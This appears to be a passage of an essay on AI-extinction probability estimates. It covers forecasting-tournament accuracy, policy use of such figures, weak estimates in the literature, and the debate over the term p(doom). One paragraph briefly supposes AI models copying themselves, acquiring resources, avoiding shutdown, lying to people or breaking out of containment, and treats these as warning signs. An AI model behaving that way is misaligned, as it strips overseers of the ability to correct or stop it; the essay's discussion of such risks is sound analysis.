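On each of the four benchmarks, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is evidence for trusting the experts on the pace of AI. It would be strong evidence, with a combined ratio of about 65, if the four results were independent, but faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together.

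The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only about AI. Their better results on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change.

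Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Neither rule is useful for forecasting extinction. The no-change rule would give it a probability of zero every year, and would be right every year until extinction happened.

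The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This supports the idea that errors partly cancel, at least on ordinary questions, which is a reason to prefer a group's median to one famous person's opinion.

Participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. The results therefore do not support the suggestion in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, and who gave the lowest estimates of AI risk, might also be the most accurate about the world.

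The 38 questions do not show that near-term accuracy is irrelevant. A question can be used to compare two groups' accuracy only if they expected different answers, and people who disagreed about long-run AI risk had made similar short-term forecasts. Karger described the same problem in the institute's later collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters. The two groups began about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected that learning the answer to even the best short-term question would close the gap by only about one point.

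Some events would be more informative. The sceptics said that their estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if METR or a similar body concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance by 2030. Carlsmith similarly writes that everyone should worry more if early systems lie to people or break out of contained environments. These examples count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that hardly any evidence could change anyone's mind. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

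The results do not yet show whether a listener should follow the AI experts' 3 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between them, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thinks it reasonable for people who will never study the arguments to adopt the rough consensus of a group they trust, but would not choose mainstream AI experts, because many of them give the arguments little attention. The answer then depends largely on which group a person trusts. Someone who trusts superforecasters will say less than 1 percent, while someone who trusts the safety researchers surveyed in 2021 might say 30 percent, though that figure is for a broader event.

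### Numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on AI forecasts, but not to forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies. A government that restricts the open release of AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited from them, and it owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. An expert estimate of 10 percent does not meet that standard if the experts cannot explain how they arrived at it.

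Karger favors publishing numbers because officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large they think it is. With published figures from experts and superforecasters, a participant can at least say "I am much less worried than these people" and explain why. He compares publishing these figures to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because governments measure inflation every month and can see which forecasters were wrong, but a shared starting point would be useful even without that check.

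Carlsmith adds that people cannot avoid taking a position by refusing to forecast. If they care about the future and try to influence it, their actions will often amount to bets about it. This includes inaction, since a government that ignores AI risk is betting that the risk is small. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI would be likely to increase it.

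The two sides are closer than they appear, since both see value in explaining the reasoning behind a figure. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's total can point to the step where they disagree. Karger accepts that a policymaker would struggle to act on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online. He cites research by Michael Horowitz and others that found US intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts, partly because decision-makers wanted explanations. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, but they call a survey that reports only the combined numbers misinformation and want policymakers to ignore it. That is unfair to a survey presented as a record of what researchers believe, but reasonable if someone presents it as a measurement of the danger.

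Karger suggests checking whether a decision would be the same on either group's figure. Suppose a $100 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction through AI by a hundredth of its current level, whatever that is. With 8 billion people alive, the results would be:

| Estimate of the risk | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.4 million | $42,000 |
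| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | $330,000 |
| 1 in 30 million (college graduates shown examples of rare events) | 2.7 | $37.5 billion |

A government willing to pay $1 million to prevent a death could fund the programme without deciding whether the experts or the superforecasters are right, but one willing to pay only $100,000 would have to decide first. The last row shows the limit of Karger's test, because a decision can be justified on both groups' figures and still be a mistake if both are far too high.

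People disagree about how often the total risk affects decisions. In the replies to *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, Gregory Lewis doubted that it affects many, since the case for working on the risk depends more on whether anyone can reduce it and on the moral value of future generations. Another commenter answered that a high enough risk makes the work worthwhile for the sake of people already alive, whatever we owe future generations.

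The invented programme also needed an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, which no p(doom) figure provides. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why such reductions are especially hard to estimate for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and then estimate how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product people will buy.

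### Why weak figures survive

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They found that existential risk researchers often keep citing poorly supported figures when better ones exist. One widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper for an estimate of extinction risk, although its author never published it and no copy is available online.

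Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on opinion, so there was less to choose from. Beard and colleagues recommend more structured ways of collecting opinions, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers. This may improve the estimates, but it also makes them less independent. Two other researchers had proposed showing experts the results of every existing method before asking for a judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would make different approaches more alike and could introduce bias. The background list in the 2022 tournament raises much the same concern.

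The tournament's own medians could now have this effect on other forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a future contest again rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, the published medians will be an obvious starting point. Forecasts might then move closer together even if no one has learned anything new.

Reputation also helps keep weak estimates in circulation. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers fear that admitting uncertainty will make them seem less credible, and those who explain their reasoning risk someone finding a mistake in it. They also observe that people often accept one well-known person's judgement more readily than a collective judgement that includes it.

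Simon Beard, the review's lead author, warned in the 2018 forum thread that even when an estimate is an honest range, commentators soon quote only its top, bottom or middle because they prefer one simple figure. After the research, he felt that it is sometimes best not to put numbers on these risks at all, though he kept working with such estimates and hoped to improve them.

### Aird's database

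Aird, who posted his 2020 database as MichaelA, knew most of the reasons to distrust the estimates in it. Many were quick guesses, it was often unclear what they referred to, and the people who made them tended to be unusually worried. He still thought the estimates were better than nothing, and probably much better than words like "plausible".

Most readers had probably already seen some of the famous figures, so Aird invited those who filled in the post's blank spreadsheet and shared their numbers to say which earlier estimates they remembered and whether they had those in mind when making their own. Asking this is useful and takes little effort, but few surveys include it.

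He argues for showing many estimates side by side because readers can then see how much they differ, whereas someone who knows only one famous figure may take it as settled. That seems right, since the famous figures will circulate whether or not anyone compiles the others. But nobody appears to have tested whether seeing many estimates reduces anchoring. A researcher could show a random half of a group the whole database and the other half only Ord's figures, then compare the estimates each half gives.

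Aird later said that if he wrote the post again, he would discuss the risk of "hedge drift", his term for the tendency of qualifications to disappear as people repeat a claim. A table of numbers encourages this by drawing attention away from the surrounding wording.

### The proposal to drop p(doom)

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people who worry about AI to give up the term, partly because speakers use it for different events and periods. King also considers it unpersuasive, because most people find explicit probabilities strange, and attaching them to a strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. King's last objection is that some people use a high p(doom) to show that they belong, and opponents use the term to dismiss everyone worried about AI as a "doomer".

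One reply to King gives an example of how the ambiguity can mislead people who agree that a loss of control is likely. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob says his is 5 percent, meaning extinction, although he thinks a loss of control is 95 percent likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice concludes that Bob expects things to go well, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether losing control would be acceptable. *Taboo P(doom)* adds that extinction and disempowerment may require different preventive measures, so a combined figure is of little use in deciding what to do.

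Another commenter doubted that the term was the real problem, arguing that believing AI might kill everyone marks a person as part of a group far more strongly than using any abbreviation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question as a quick way to notice a disagreement, though not as a topic for two people who already know the arguments. It treats an answer below 1 percent from someone working at a leading AI company as a sign that the person probably has not understood the arguments. The superforecasters' median was below 1 percent after four months of discussion, so this use of the number seems a good example of what King fears.

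With a general audience, King would say "it's risky" or "we're gambling with our lives". These phrases avoid false precision but leave the size of the risk even less clear. Rodriguez told Karger that when someone calls AI risk high, they could mean 2 percent, 40 percent or 80 percent. For an audience comfortable with probability, King recommends stating exactly which event one means. This seems the better of the two suggestions, because it keeps the numbers and gives up only the label "p(doom)".

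### What a reusable figure should state

Anyone who publishes a catastrophe probability should also state the event, the period, the conditions, who the respondents were, the answer format, and whether the respondents had weighed other people's views.

People who disagree sharply about the risk over one period can give similar figures for a longer one. In the institute's collaboration, the sceptics' final estimate for an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. Both groups also thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such outcomes might occur.

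A forecast's conditions need particular care, because a forecast that states none already includes whatever the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. One of Aird's readers worried that someone told of "a 5 percent chance we all die" would take it as fixed, and suggested saying instead that the chance is 10 percent if humanity does not take the problem seriously. Aird replied that this could mislead too, since a listener might think the chance stays at 10 percent even if humanity does take it seriously. The clearest solution is to give a number for each case.

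Forecasts made before people saw one another's answers are also useful. Karger reports that the AI experts' median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 6 percent in their first, private forecasts and 3 percent at the end of the tournament, while the superforecasters' median went from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. He puts little weight on the change, which could reflect persuasion or the news at the time. People quote the later number, but a reader who wants the experts' judgement before the debate should use 6 percent. Even that forecast came after the experts had received the background list.

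Two well-known medians, with all six details, would look like this:

| | AI researchers, 2023 | AI experts in the tournament, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 5% | 3% |
| Event | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, through AI advances | World population below 5,000 because of AI |
| Period | No limit | By 2100 |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Sample | 1,321 answers, from a survey with a 15% response rate | 29 specialists |
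| Answer format | Percentage | Percentage |
| Other people's views | Unknown | Seen in a background list and four months of discussion |
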